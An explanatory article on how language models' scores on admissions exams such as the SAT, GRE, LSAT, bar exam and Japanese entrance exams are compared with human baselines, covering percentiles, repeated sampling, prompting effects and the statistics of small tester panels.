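# Comparing language models with people on admissions exams: human baselines, repeated sampling and prompting

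## What is compared: exams, scores and model answers

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers often test these models on the exams people sit to enter a university or professional school. In the United States, these include the SAT for undergraduate courses, the GRE for graduate programmes, the GMAT for business schools and the LSAT for law schools. Other countries have national entrance exams, such as China's gaokao. The questions already exist, most have one right answer, and many people have sat the exams, so it is natural to compare a model's score with a human one.

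The human baseline is the human score that a model's score is compared with. It can come from everyone who sat the exam or from a few people whom the researchers recruited. The model's score can change with the instructions that accompany the question, and even under identical instructions a model may answer the same question differently on a second try.

### From correct answers to a percentile

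Suppose a student takes a paper SAT practice test and gets 50 of the 66 Reading and Writing questions and 40 of the 54 Math questions right. The student's accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly, is 75.8% in Reading and Writing, 74.1% in Math and 75% overall.

Colleges receive a scaled score rather than that 75%. The exam's owner derives it from the number of correct answers so that hard and easy forms of the test give comparable results. *Scoring Your Paper SAT Practice Test #11*, a guide from College Board, which owns the SAT, converts the student's 50 correct Reading and Writing answers to a score of 580–640 and the 40 correct Math answers to 570–630. Each section is scored from 200 to 800 and the total is their sum, according to College Board's *SAT Weekend Understanding Scores For Students and Families* (2025), so this student's total is between 1150 and 1270, with a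 midpoint of 1210. The scoring guide gives ranges because counting correct answers only approximates the scoring of the actual SAT, which is digital and adapts to how well the student is doing.

A percentile then gives the percentage of a named group of test takers who scored below a given score. (Some definitions also include ties, as College Board's *SAT Nationally Representative and User Percentiles* does by counting students at or below the score.) The same score can have different percentiles in different groups. *SAT percentiles explained*, a page from the test-preparation company Achievable, puts a total of 1210 at the 77th percentile among recent SAT takers and the 82nd nationally. College Board bases the national figure on a study weighted to represent every US student in 11th and 12th grade, including those who would not normally take the SAT, and the figure for recent takers on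 the actual scores of students who graduated in the past three school years.

Scaled scores do not rise in proportion to correct answers. In Math, going from 20 right answers to 21 leaves the score range at 390–430, while going from 40 to 41 raises both ends of the range by 20 points. Blind guessing also typically earns more than the minimum score. All 66 Reading and Writing questions and 40 of the 54 Math questions on this test have four options, and the other 14 Math questions require a typed number. Someone who guesses throughout can expect about 16 right answers in Reading and Writing and 10 in Math, which convert to a total of 560–680.

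So a ten-point lead in accuracy does not correspond to a fixed number of scaled points or percentiles. The conversion table also applies only to one form of one exam, so a researcher who pools questions from many practice books has no table to use and can report only accuracy.

### How a model answers a question

Here is an SAT-style data-analysis question. A circle graph shows the favourite drinks of 200 students (coffee 50%, tea 30%, water 20%), and the test taker must work out how many chose coffee. The options are (A) 60, (B) 100, (C) 40, (D) 50 and (E) "cannot be determined".

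The researcher's software puts the question and its options into a prompt, the text the model receives, and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If the question includes a picture of the graph, a model that accepts images converts the picture into numerical units and processes them alongside the tokens. For a text-only model, somebody has to describe the graph in words or leave the question out.

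From all this the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, and it goes on like this until the model produces an end marker or the response reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response $t_1,\dots,t_n$ to a prompt $q$ is therefore a product, with one factor per token:

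$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid q)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid q, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

A setting called temperature controls how random each draw is. The model generates the answer letter the same way it generates any other text, so its response might be just "B" or a paragraph that works out half of 200 and ends with "so the answer is B".

A second program then has to find the letter and compare it with the answer key. This step can affect the score. A crude rule that takes the first capital letter between A and E would record "A total of 200 students..." as option A. If a response reaches the length limit while the model is still working, there is no letter to find, and the question counts as wrong even if the working was sound. For questions with typed numbers, the program also needs to treat equivalent answers as equal, such as 8.6 and 43/5, both of which College Board accepts for one Math question.

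Suppose that, by the time the response gets to "the answer is", the model gives B a probability of 0.8, D a probability of 0.15 (somebody who confuses the percentage with the number of students would pick D) and the other options the remaining 0.05. Over ten tries one would expect about eight right answers. One pass through all the questions, with one sampled answer to each, is a run. If $p_j$ is the probability that a response to question $j$ ends in the right answer, then the expected accuracy of a run over $N$ questions is

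$$\frac{100}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j$$

and any single run will come out somewhat above or below that. Researchers can avoid the draw by reading off the model's probabilities for the option letters and taking the largest. That gives the same answer every time, but it requires access to the probabilities, and it leaves the model no room to write out any working before it commits to a letter.

### ESTBOOK, a benchmark with a human column

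The coffee question comes from the documentation of ESTBOOK, a benchmark, or fixed set of questions for testing models. ESTBOOK contains 10,576 questions of 29 types from five exams. Two of the exams, TOEFL and IELTS, test the English of non-native speakers, and universities often require one of them from foreign applicants.

| Exam | Question types in ESTBOOK |
|---|---|
| SAT (7) | information and ideas; craft and structure; expression of ideas; English conventions; algebra; data analysis; geometry and trigonometry |
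| GRE (6) | text completion; sentence equivalence; reading comprehension; quantitative comparison; numeric entry; data interpretation |
| GMAT (5) | critical reasoning; reading comprehension; problem solving; data sufficiency; integrated reasoning |
| TOEFL (5) | reading: factual information, inference and reference, text and sentence; listening: factual information, inference |
| IELTS (6) | reading: identifying information, matching sentences, completion; listening: identification and matching, completion and labelling, short answer |

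All of these questions are objective, so a marker can check the answers against a key. None requires an essay or a spoken answer, although the full GRE, TOEFL and IELTS include writing. The researchers measure accuracy, except on TOEFL, where they use the F1 score to allow partial credit. F1 combines the share of chosen options that are right with the share of right options that the test taker chose. If someone has to pick three statements and picks two right ones and a wrong one, both shares are two-thirds and the F1 score is 0.67, whereas all-or-nothing marking would give zero.

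The researchers took the questions from public practice exams, official guides and open educational websites. They rebuilt the tables, figures and audio clips and tidied the wording, partly to make it less likely that a model had met an item word for word in its training data. They could not check for such overlap, because the companies behind the models do not release their training data, and they list this as a limitation. (Students who prepared from the same books would have a similar advantage.)

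ESTBOOK mainly tests whether models would make good tutors. Its questions come with reasoning steps and explanations of the mistakes that lead people to the wrong options. Comparing models with people is more of a by-product, but ESTBOOK is unusually convenient for this because both answered the same kinds of question and it reports their results together.

Five students make up the human side, and the human column gives their average accuracy on each question type. On the other side are six models: OpenAI's GPT-4V and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max. Most of them were current in 2025, and GPT-4V was already old by then. The researchers gave every model the questions under three kinds of prompt:

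- Few-shot prompting, which ESTBOOK calls in-context learning, puts solved example questions in front of the real one.
- Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write intermediate steps before its answer.
- Tree-of-thought prompting has the model propose several partial lines of reasoning, judge them and continue the best.

Each model was run five times with each prompt, at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, and the reported score is the mean. Each question type therefore has one human average, over five people, and eighteen model averages, each over five runs of one model with one prompt.

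The documentation of these runs is not entirely consistent. An appendix table of settings for "all experiments" lists a single temperature, 0.7, a cap of 2,048 tokens per response, and a rule that ends the response at the first line break. Taken literally, this rule would cut off a step-by-step solution after its first line. GPT-5's chain-of-thought scores on verbal questions are often above 80%, so this probably did not happen, and the table may describe some other set-up. The token cap would matter more if it did apply, because GPT-5 is a reasoning model, trained to produce a long internal chain of thought before it answers, which can use up 2,048 tokens before any answer appears.

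ESTBOOK also exists in two versions with different results, so anyone citing them needs to specify the version. The first, from May 2025, has no human column. The later version replaces four of the first version's six models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3.2 90B and Gemini Pro) with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5.

For a follow-up experiment, the later version lists chain-of-thought scores on twelve question types. On eleven of them, GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4o, its much weaker predecessor, did in the first version. On GMAT problem solving, for instance, GPT-5 scored 31.1% and GPT-4o scored 33.3%. GPT-4V's scores are identical to the decimal in both versions on eleven of the twelve types, so the later version probably reuses the earlier runs for that model. These scores don't establish why GPT-5 did worse, but when a stronger model does slightly worse almost everywhere,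 the likelier explanation is something in the set-up, such as the prompt, the length limit or the program that extracts the answers. The GPT-5 scores are therefore better evidence of how it did under these conditions than of what it can do.

### One row of the results

On SAT algebra the five testers average 55.1%. GPT-5 averages 31.7% with few-shot prompting, 53.2% with chain-of-thought and 76.1% with tree-of-thought.

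GPT-5 scores 23.4 points below the students on algebra with few-shot prompting, 1.9 points below with chain-of-thought prompting, and 21.0 points above with tree-of-thought prompting. The model and the students' score are the same in all three comparisons. A report that gave only one of these results would be accurate, but readers could draw opposite conclusions depending on which one it gave.

No table converts figures such as 76.1% into scaled SAT scores or percentiles, because algebra is only part of the Math section and the questions do not come from a single test form. For the same reason, published SAT results could not provide a human accuracy for these questions, so ESTBOOK needed its own testers.

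The questions themselves deserve a look too. ESTBOOK's sample item for SAT algebra is the equation

$$\frac{2x-3}{x+1}=4$$

with the options 7, −7, 7/3, −7/3 and "no solution exists". Multiplying out gives $2x-3=4x+4$, so $x=-7/2$, which is not among the options. It also has five options, where the answer key from College Board uses only four letters. Perhaps somebody wrote it just to illustrate the question type, and a single faulty item is weak evidence about thousands of others. If items like it did get into the scored set, though, neither students nor models could get them right except by matching a faulty key, and the percentages on this row would be harder to interpret for both.

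Even with flawless questions, whether GPT-5 beats students at SAT algebra would depend on which students, runs and prompt are compared. The 55.1% is the average for five students whose individual scores have a standard deviation of 14.2 points, and a different five might have averaged something else. Each GPT-5 figure is a mean over five passes at five temperatures, but a user who asks once gets only one draw. The choice among three prompts changes the model's score by 44.4 points.

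## Human baselines from everyone who sat the exam

ESTBOOK's researchers recruited testers, but someone who gives a model one complete form of an exam may not need to, because the exam's owner has often published how everyone scored. A human baseline built from these results is a population baseline.

The test takers in a population baseline are hard to match in any other way. Some 12 million students sit China's gaokao every year and 1.7 million take the SAT, according to *AGIEval*, a benchmark of exam questions (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2024). Many of them have studied for months, and they work under supervision and time limits to win a university place. With so many scores, chance hardly affects the average. When a population baseline misleads, it is usually because it describes the wrong group of people or because the model's score beside it measures something else.

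### Looking up a model's percentile

The best-known example is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compared GPT-4 with human test takers on more than twenty exams. OpenAI had the model answer past papers and practice exams, then combined its multiple-choice and written marks into an overall score using each exam's published method. It then found where that score fell in the most recent distribution of human scores.

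For the two multiple-choice parts of the GRE, the conversion is short enough to write out. If $a$ is the fraction of questions answered correctly, then

$$\text{scaled score} = 130 + 40a$$

GPT-4 got 163 in the Quantitative section and 169 in Verbal, so it must have answered about 82.5% and 97.5% of the questions correctly. OpenAI puts these scores at roughly the 80th and 99th percentiles. A version of GPT-4 without image input got 165 in Verbal, which is two points more than the full model's Quantitative score but at the 96th percentile. People get high scores much more often in the Quantitative section, so the same score beats fewer people there.

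Researchers who have only a pool of questions sometimes do the reverse and try to convert published human scores into a measure resembling accuracy.

### AGIEval's average test taker

AGIEval took this second route. It contains 8,062 questions from exams including the gaokao, the SAT and the LSAT, and scores models by the percentage they answer correctly. For the human baselines, the first version, *AGIEval* (2023), describes taking the scores of a test taker in the middle of the distribution and of one in the top 1%, and rescaling them so that full marks equal 100. The results below are for GPT-4 when instructed to reason step by step. They are mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is now several generations old.

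| Task | Human average | Human top | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Math | 66 | 94 | 95.0 |
| SAT English | 66 | 94 | 85.9 |
| LSAT logical reasoning | 56 | 91 | 80.6 |
| LSAT reading comprehension | 56 | 91 | 85.1 |
| LSAT analytical reasoning | 56 | 91 | 34.4 |
| Gaokao English | 69 | 91 | 92.5 |
| Gaokao physics | 71 | 94 | 45.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 40 | 90 | 47.7 |

The percentages in the human columns are shares of the maximum scaled score, not accuracies. On the SAT, 66% means a score of 1056 out of 1600. Because the scale starts at 400, the blind guesser from the previous section would get about 22% of the questions right but receive 35–43% of the maximum score.

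AGIEval's human average for the SAT, 66%, is probably a few percentage points too high. On the Math section, 66% of 800 points is 528. On the College Board practice test, 20 right answers out of 54 earn about 410 points and 40 earn about 600, so 528 points takes roughly 32 right answers, or 60%. The high average understates the models' performance relative to people, but GPT-4's lead of 29 percentage points over the average is much too large for this to matter. Its lead over the top 1% is only one percentage point, which an error of a few points in the conversion could create or erase.

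The LSAT figures can't come from the same rule. The LSAT scale runs from 120 to 180, and 56% of 180 is 101, which is below the minimum score. A score 56% of the way from 120 to 180 is about 154, which is plausible for an average test taker. So the human columns probably mix at least two conversions.

The LSAT also has only one overall score, so the same human scores of 56 and 91 appear beside all three of its sections. Zhong and colleagues conclude from the results that models struggle with complex reasoning such as the analytical section. GPT-4 clearly did badly there, since its 34.4% isn't far above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. But the 56 is people's score on the whole exam, and if they also find the analytical section harder than the others, the real gap is smaller than 22 points. Pooling the three sections, weighted by their numbers of questions (230, 510 and 260),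 gives GPT-4 an accuracy of about 71%, which is the right figure to compare with a score for the whole exam.

The gaokao has separate results for each subject, but students' scores cover the entire exam paper, including the questions with pictures and those that need a human marker, which AGIEval left out.

The human figures for MATH, a dataset of school competition problems, don't come from exam results. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) reports results from university students who attempted 20 of the problems. One who does not like mathematics got 8 right (40%), and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 (90%). AGIEval uses these two scores as the average and the top of the human range. The abstract of AGIEval's published version lists "math contests" among the exams on which GPT-4 exceeds average human performance,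 but for this dataset that means GPT-4 did somewhat better than one student who dislikes the subject.

### Brazil's national exam

Godoy (2025) made a similar comparison in *Alvorada-Bench*, using newer models and making a larger claim. In August 2025 Godoy gave twenty models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek the benchmark's 4,515 multiple-choice questions, which come from five Brazilian university entrance exams. More than 4 million people sat the largest of these exams, the national ENEM, in 2024.

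On the ENEM 2024 questions, all twenty models beat the average Brazilian student in humanities, natural sciences and languages. OpenAI's o3 answered every languages question correctly and scored at least 94% in each subject area. GPT-4.1 Nano, the weakest of the twenty, scored below the average student only in mathematics. Godoy writes that models "now systematically outperform Brazilian students" in most areas of the exam.

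The students in this comparison are probably not the 4 million, though. Godoy took the human figures from a paper that Locatelli and colleagues released in August 2024, and the 2024 exam took place that November, so the human average must come from an earlier year. This means the models and the students answered different questions. I don't expect this to change the overall picture, since a national average seldom moves very far in a year or two.

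A second mismatch, which could matter more, is that the students answered questions the models never saw. The benchmark is text-only, so Godoy used a language model to filter out questions that depend on a graph, diagram, map or geometric figure. If those questions are harder than the rest, the models faced an easier exam, and the difference would be most noticeable in mathematics and the natural sciences. The students' accuracy on only the remaining questions would be a better baseline.

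Some datasets include human results with the questions. Takami, Sekine and Miyao (2025) built a benchmark from Japan's Center Test, formerly the national university entrance exam, and included average student scores, so anyone who tests a model on it can compare the model's score with a human average from the same source.

### The argument from a percentile

An average can only show that a model did better than a typical test taker. A percentile seems to allow a stronger statement: "The model is at the 90th percentile, so it beats 90% of applicants." This sounds like a restatement of the definition, but it needs several premises:

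1. The model earned its score on questions as hard as those in the real exam, and the markers were as strict as the exam's own.
2. Of the people in the percentile table, 90% scored lower than this.
3. The people in the table are the applicants whom the conclusion is about.
4. The model would get about the same score if it took the exam again.
5. To "beat" somebody means to score higher on this exam, and nothing more.

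Only the second premise follows from the definition of a percentile, and even then ties can cause problems. In the best-known case, the third premise changed the result by more than 20 percentile points, though it looks like a formality. The fourth depends on how much a model's answers vary between runs. Many readers go wrong on the fifth by taking a higher exam score to mean that the model would make a better student or lawyer.

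### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The Uniform Bar Exam is a licensing exam for lawyers in many US states. It has a maximum of 400 points, half for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for essays and practical writing tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298, around the 90th percentile, and used the phrase "the top 10% of test takers" in the abstract of its report. The report cites the score distributions used for most of the other exams but gives no source for the bar exam percentile.

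In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to find percentiles for the bar exam, which the organisation that writes it does not publish. The researchers who gave GPT-4 the exam mentioned in a footnote to an early draft that they had used a percentile chart from "a recent exam administration". The best-known charts of this kind come from Illinois, which published them for its own, similar exam until 2019. In the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile, so GPT-4's reported percentile probably came from there.

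February is an unusual baseline because most new law graduates take the exam in July, and many February test takers failed it the previous summer. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 test takers were repeating the exam. The median score in the state's February chart is about 264, compared with 282 for July. GPT-4's score of 298 drops to the 68th percentile on the July chart.

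July test-takers also include repeaters (an estimated 23% nationally), so Martínez also estimated where GPT-4 would stand among people taking the exam for the first time. No table exists for this group, but their average on the multiple-choice half was 143.8. Since the essays use the same scale, the estimate assumes an average total of twice that, 287.6. It also assumes that scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and derives the spread from New York's pass rate. This puts GPT-4's score of 298 at the 62nd percentile of first-time takers.

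The last group consists of the first-time takers who passed. The most common pass mark is 270, and the model distribution has 31% of first-timers below it. If $F(x)$ is the fraction of first-timers with a score below $x$, the percentile among those who passed is

$$100\times\frac{F(298)-F(270)}{1-F(270)} = 100\times\frac{0.62-0.31}{1-0.31}\approx 45$$

(The paper's abstract has about 48 instead of 45. That matches its table entry for a score of 300, so it may be a rounded-up score rather than a separate result.)

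| Comparison group | Total score (298) | Multiple choice (158) | Essays (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. By comparison, College Board publishes SAT percentiles for two groups, and the percentile for a score of 1210 differs by only five points between them.

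VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the simulated exam reject the conclusion that GPT-4 belongs near the 68th percentile. I still find the case against the February chart convincing. Anyone who reads "the top 10% of test takers" will think of everybody who takes the bar exam, and a group made up mostly of people who recently failed it does not represent them well. The lower figures are less certain. The July figures come from a real table, but it covers a similar exam in a single state. The figures for first-time takers and for people who passed depend on the bell curve and the New York pass rate.

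The 45th percentile is no more correct than the other figures. It compares GPT-4 only with people who passed, a strong group in which someone at the 45th percentile has passed with 28 points to spare. Which row to use depends on the claim. The July and first-time figures support the claim that GPT-4 does better than most people who try to become lawyers. The last row is the closest test of whether GPT-4 does better on the exam than most people who became lawyers, and it doesn't support that claim.

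The bar exam also raises doubts about the premise about marking, at least for the essays. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part and got 75.6% accuracy, almost the same as the original 75.7%. But the researchers who ran the exam graded the essays themselves, by comparing them with good answers published by the state of Maryland. They did not report using the official marking guidelines, and they had no training as bar examiners. Real examiners also mark practice essays first to make sure that they agree with one another. The essay score of 140 and the total of 298 could therefore be too high or too low, whichever group of people they are compared with.

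### Eight models and a perfect LSAT

GPT-4 got 163 on the LSAT in 2023, around the 88th percentile. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports a score of 180, the maximum. Ku tested eight reasoning models, six large and two small. The developers of the two small models trained them to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

The main test was the LSAT given in April 2025, which the exam's owner later published. It has 77 questions, 50 on logical reasoning (analysing short arguments) and 27 on reading comprehension. All eight models' training data ends before that date, so it could not have included the test. Ku also used 1,037 questions from ten older tests. These allow more precise comparisons, although some may have been in the models' training data.

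The model received each question separately, even when several shared a reading passage. In the baseline condition, the prompt contained the question, its five options and a one-sentence request for the answer, and Ku scored one response per question.

| Model | Right answers, April 2025 (of 77) | Accuracy, April 2025 | Accuracy, 1,037 older questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 77 | 100.0% | 97.2% |
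| GPT-5 | 76 | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76 | 98.7% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76 | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 | 96.1% | 98.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 71 | 92.2% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 43 | 55.8% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 41 | 53.2% | 63.2% |

Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered every question correctly. GPT-5 missed one, but its 76 right answers also convert to 180, the highest scaled score on this test.

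Ku then varied the wording of the prompt, the order of the answer options, the number of samples per question, and whether the model could reason before answering. Changing the order of the options had very little effect. On the older questions, it changed no model's accuracy by more than 0.8 percentage points, so the models are unlikely to have relied on a habit such as favouring option A.

These results leave little doubt that the large models answer LSAT questions better than a typical applicant. However, some of the rise from GPT-4's 163 to 180 could come from a change in the exam. The April 2025 LSAT no longer had an analytical reasoning section, where GPT-4 answered only about a third of the questions correctly in AGIEval. Students also have to answer all 77 questions within a time limit and get tired, while a model starts afresh with every question.

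Kimi's perfect score belongs to one run with one prompt. With the two other prompts that Ku tried, the same model got 76 and 74 questions right. On the older questions it made 29 mistakes and came fifth among the six large models, while GPT-5 made 12 mistakes and came first. If Kimi answers each question correctly with a probability of 0.972, its accuracy on the older tests, then the chance of getting 77 in a row right is

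$$0.972^{77}\approx 0.11$$

The same calculation gives about 0.4 for GPT-5. Both numbers are rough, because the calculation treats all questions as equally hard. GPT-5 seems more likely than Kimi to get a perfect result, but Kimi happened to get one.

### What a ceiling hides

Every exam has a maximum score, and a test taker who only just reaches it gets the same score as one who could have answered much harder questions.

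Some people also reach the LSAT's maximum score of 180. Ku is wrong that "even the strongest human performers" fall short of it, since the same paper relies on a human expert who scored 180 to review some of its training material. A model that scores 180 is far above the average applicant, but the exam can't show whether it is better or worse than the people who also scored 180.

The effect on percentiles depends on how many test takers get the top score. If a fraction $s$ of them get it, nobody can outscore more than the remaining $1-s$. For example, the Advanced Placement exams, which US high-school students take for college credit, have only five grades, and about 15% of students get the top grade, a 5, in biology. GPT-4 also got a 5, which OpenAI reports as the 85th to 100th percentile. The lower number counts only the students who did worse, and the upper one also includes those who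 tied. It would therefore be correct to say that GPT-4 beat 85% of students but false to say that it beat 100%, though both claims could cite the same row of the table.

A ceiling can also make two very different models look alike. GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, both got a 5 in art history, environmental science and psychology, although GPT-3.5 was far behind on the bar exam and the LSAT.

Harder questions, or more of them, get around a ceiling. Ku's 1,037 older questions separate GPT-5 from Kimi better than the 77 new ones do. However, no human scores have been published for that combined set, so the extra precision helps compare models with one another but not with people.

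### Entrance exams in Japan in 2026

Even the best applicants lose many marks on the hardest entrance exams, so a model can score noticeably higher than they do. The clearest results for 2026 are from Japan, where reports compare models with quite different human scores.

About 500,000 people a year sit Japan's Common Test, which most universities use as the first stage of admissions. In January 2026 ChatGPT scored 97% on the subjects typically taken by applicants to one of the University of Tokyo's humanities programmes, up from 91% in 2025 and 66% in 2024. bne IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan's university entrance exams* compares this with a figure of 89%, which is an estimate by Kawaijuku, a chain of exam-preparation schools, rather than an official result.

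The University of Tokyo then holds its own second-stage exam, with written answers. Nagase, a company that runs a rival chain of preparatory schools, tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 on it in February. All three got more than 80% of the marks in both humanities and science, and Claude scored highest, at close to 90%. *2026年東大二次試験* (2026), Nagase's press release on the results, compares the models with the usual minimum for admission, about 60%. That makes sense for judging whether a model would get in, but the 60% is for the two stages combined, while the models' scores are for the second stage alone. A pass mark also doesn't show how many applicants the models beat.

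LifePrompt, an AI company in Tokyo, made the most ambitious comparison, working with Kawaijuku and using both stages. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026) gives the results out of 550 points. In science, ChatGPT scored 503, compared with 453 for the best successful applicant to Science III, the medical track and the hardest programme to enter. In humanities, ChatGPT scored 452 and the best successful applicant scored 434. ChatGPT got all 120 points in mathematics for science applicants, up from 38 in the company's test a year earlier. The model was GPT-5.2 Thinking, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 496 in science, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*.

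The top applicant's score is the most demanding human baseline an exam can provide. A model that really beats it has beaten everyone who sat the exam, so it doesn't matter whether the comparison group is February or July examinees. The comparison still assumes equally strict marking, because teachers from Kawaijuku graded ChatGPT's written answers while the university's own examiners graded the applicants'. The result would flip if the teachers were too generous by more than 50 points in science, or by 19 points out of 550 in humanities.

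## Human baselines from a small panel of testers

Tang, Sundar and colleagues (2025) introduced ESTBOOK, a mixture of practice questions, in *Are LLMs Ready for English Standardized Tests?* No applicant scores are available for this mixture, and the researchers had no access to the exam companies' difficulty ratings for their own questions. They therefore needed a tester panel, a small group of people who answer benchmark questions to provide a human baseline.

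A panel avoids some of the mismatches that come with published exam results, because people and models can answer the same questions and be marked with the same answer key. But the baseline then depends on a handful of people instead of millions, so who they are and how lucky they were on the day can affect it a lot.

Many benchmark papers have no human baseline, and those that do often omit how many people were tested. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a survey of papers on language-model benchmarks, found 146 papers with a human baseline and 305 without one. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the papers behind 101 benchmarks made of questions about images. It found that 52 had no human baseline and another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people who produced it.

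### ESTBOOK's five students

Each of ESTBOOK's five students had recently prepared for and taken at least one of the exams. For every question type, Tang and colleagues report the students' average score and the standard deviation, which measures how far individual scores typically lie from that average. They don't state in the paper or its appendices how many questions each student answered, which exams those questions came from, or whether there was a time limit.

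The number of questions affects how to read the spread between students. At one minute per question, all 10,576 would take 176 hours, so the students probably answered only a sample. Suppose a student has the same probability $p$ of getting any algebra question right and answers $m$ of them. Luck alone then gives the student's percentage score a standard deviation of

$$100\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

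With $p=0.55$, this is about 3 points if the student answers all 243 algebra questions in ESTBOOK, but 11 points if the student answers only 20. The observed standard deviation on algebra was 14.2 points. If each student answered all 243 questions, the five must have differed a lot in ability, but if each answered only 20, much of the difference could be luck. And if all five got the same 20 questions and these happened to be hard, all five scores would be too low, and comparing the students with one another wouldn't reveal it.

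The human averages also depend on which students answered which questions. GMAT data sufficiency questions, for instance, ask whether two statements contain enough information to solve a problem. A student who had prepared only for the TOEFL may never have seen one, and that unfamiliarity would lower the average. If each student instead answered only questions from exams they had taken, some of the averages come from fewer than five people.

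At best, the human column estimates how students like these five would do on similar questions under the same conditions, not how the average SAT or GMAT applicant would do.

### How far off an average of five can be

The spread of the testers' scores shows roughly how much the average would change with a different panel. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the scores of $n$ testers. Their mean, standard deviation and standard error are

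$$\bar{x}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2},\qquad \text{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The standard error is how far the panel's mean would typically lie from the true mean if researchers repeated the study with new testers. A 95% confidence interval for the true mean is

$$\bar{x}\pm t_{n-1}\times\text{SE}$$

The multiplier $t_{n-1}$ comes from Student's t distribution. It is about 1.96 for a large sample but 2.776 for five testers, because five scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation and the interval has to allow for that uncertainty too.

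On SAT algebra, the standard error is $14.2/\sqrt{5}\approx 6.4$ points. Multiplying it by 2.776 gives 17.6, so the interval around the students' mean of 55.1% runs from about 37% to 73%. If researchers repeatedly drew new random panels, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true average.

GPT-5's 1.9-point deficit with chain-of-thought prompting is much smaller than the margin of error of ±17.6 points, which doesn't include the variation between the model's own runs.

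Algebra is the extreme case. The other extreme is TOEFL listening questions about facts, where the students hardly differed:

| Question type | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT algebra | 55.1 | 14.2 | 6.4 | 37 to 73 |
| TOEFL listening, factual information | 93.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 92 to 94 |

The median standard deviation across the 29 question types is 5.5 points, which gives a margin of about 7 points either way.

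The TOEFL interval is probably less precise than it looks. ESTBOOK has 300 of these questions. If five equally good students each had a 93.1% chance of answering each question correctly, their scores would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points (ignoring partial credit). That is more than twice the 0.6 that Tang and colleagues report. The students' scores could be this close if they all missed the same few hard questions. But with 29 question types and only five students, a few standard deviations are bound to come out small by chance, and each produces an interval that is too narrow.

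The calculation also depends on the panel size. If only three of the five students had answered the algebra questions, with the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would run from 20% to 90%. Tang and colleagues would have needed about 34 students to reduce the margin to 5 points. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many students.

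The interval from 37% to 73% describes uncertainty about the average score, not the range in which most students score. The corresponding 95% range for one more student's score is 12% to 98%, so the panel's results are almost useless for predicting how any particular student would do.

### Four human scores

"The human score" can mean at least four different things. Suppose five testers answer five questions, with a tick for each right answer:

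| Tester | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | 60% |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | 60% |
| C | ✓ | ✓ | | | | 40% |
| D | ✓ | | ✓ | | | 40% |
| E | ✓ | | | | | 20% |

- The average tester scores 44%.
- The best testers score 60%.
- The panel's majority answer scores 40%, because more than half of the testers are right only on Q1 and Q2.
- The share of questions that at least one tester solved is 80%.

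A model that scores 50% on these questions beats the average tester and the majority but not the best testers, and it is 30 points below the last figure.

ESTBOOK's human column gives the average scores of five students. The paper doesn't report the best student's algebra score, but the mean of 55.1% and standard deviation of 14.2 points put it between about 61% and 81%. It would be lowest if four students scored about 61% and the fifth about 30%, and highest if four scored about 49% and the fifth about 81%. GPT-5's highest algebra score, 76.1% with tree-of-thought prompting, is above the students' average but may not be above the best student's score.

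Scoring a panel by its majority answer raises its accuracy on questions most people get right and lowers it on questions most people get wrong. If five people each have an independent 70% chance of answering correctly, the majority is right 84% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Kang and colleagues use majority answers for part of their comparison between people and twenty models on 960 questions about images. They count ties as correct, which slightly favors the people, but every model still got at least 32 questions right that the human majority got wrong. On one question about a small detail in a large image, 13 of 14 models of one kind were right, while at most two of five people were right under any test condition, so the majority was wrong even though some people could answer the question.

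The share of questions that at least one person solved is the most generous human score, and it grows with the size of the panel. On multiple-choice questions it can be high even if nobody knows anything. When five people guess blindly among five options, the chance that at least one of them is right is

$$1-0.8^5\approx 67\%$$

That would be 12 points above the average algebra score of ESTBOOK's students. This score makes more sense for open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely.

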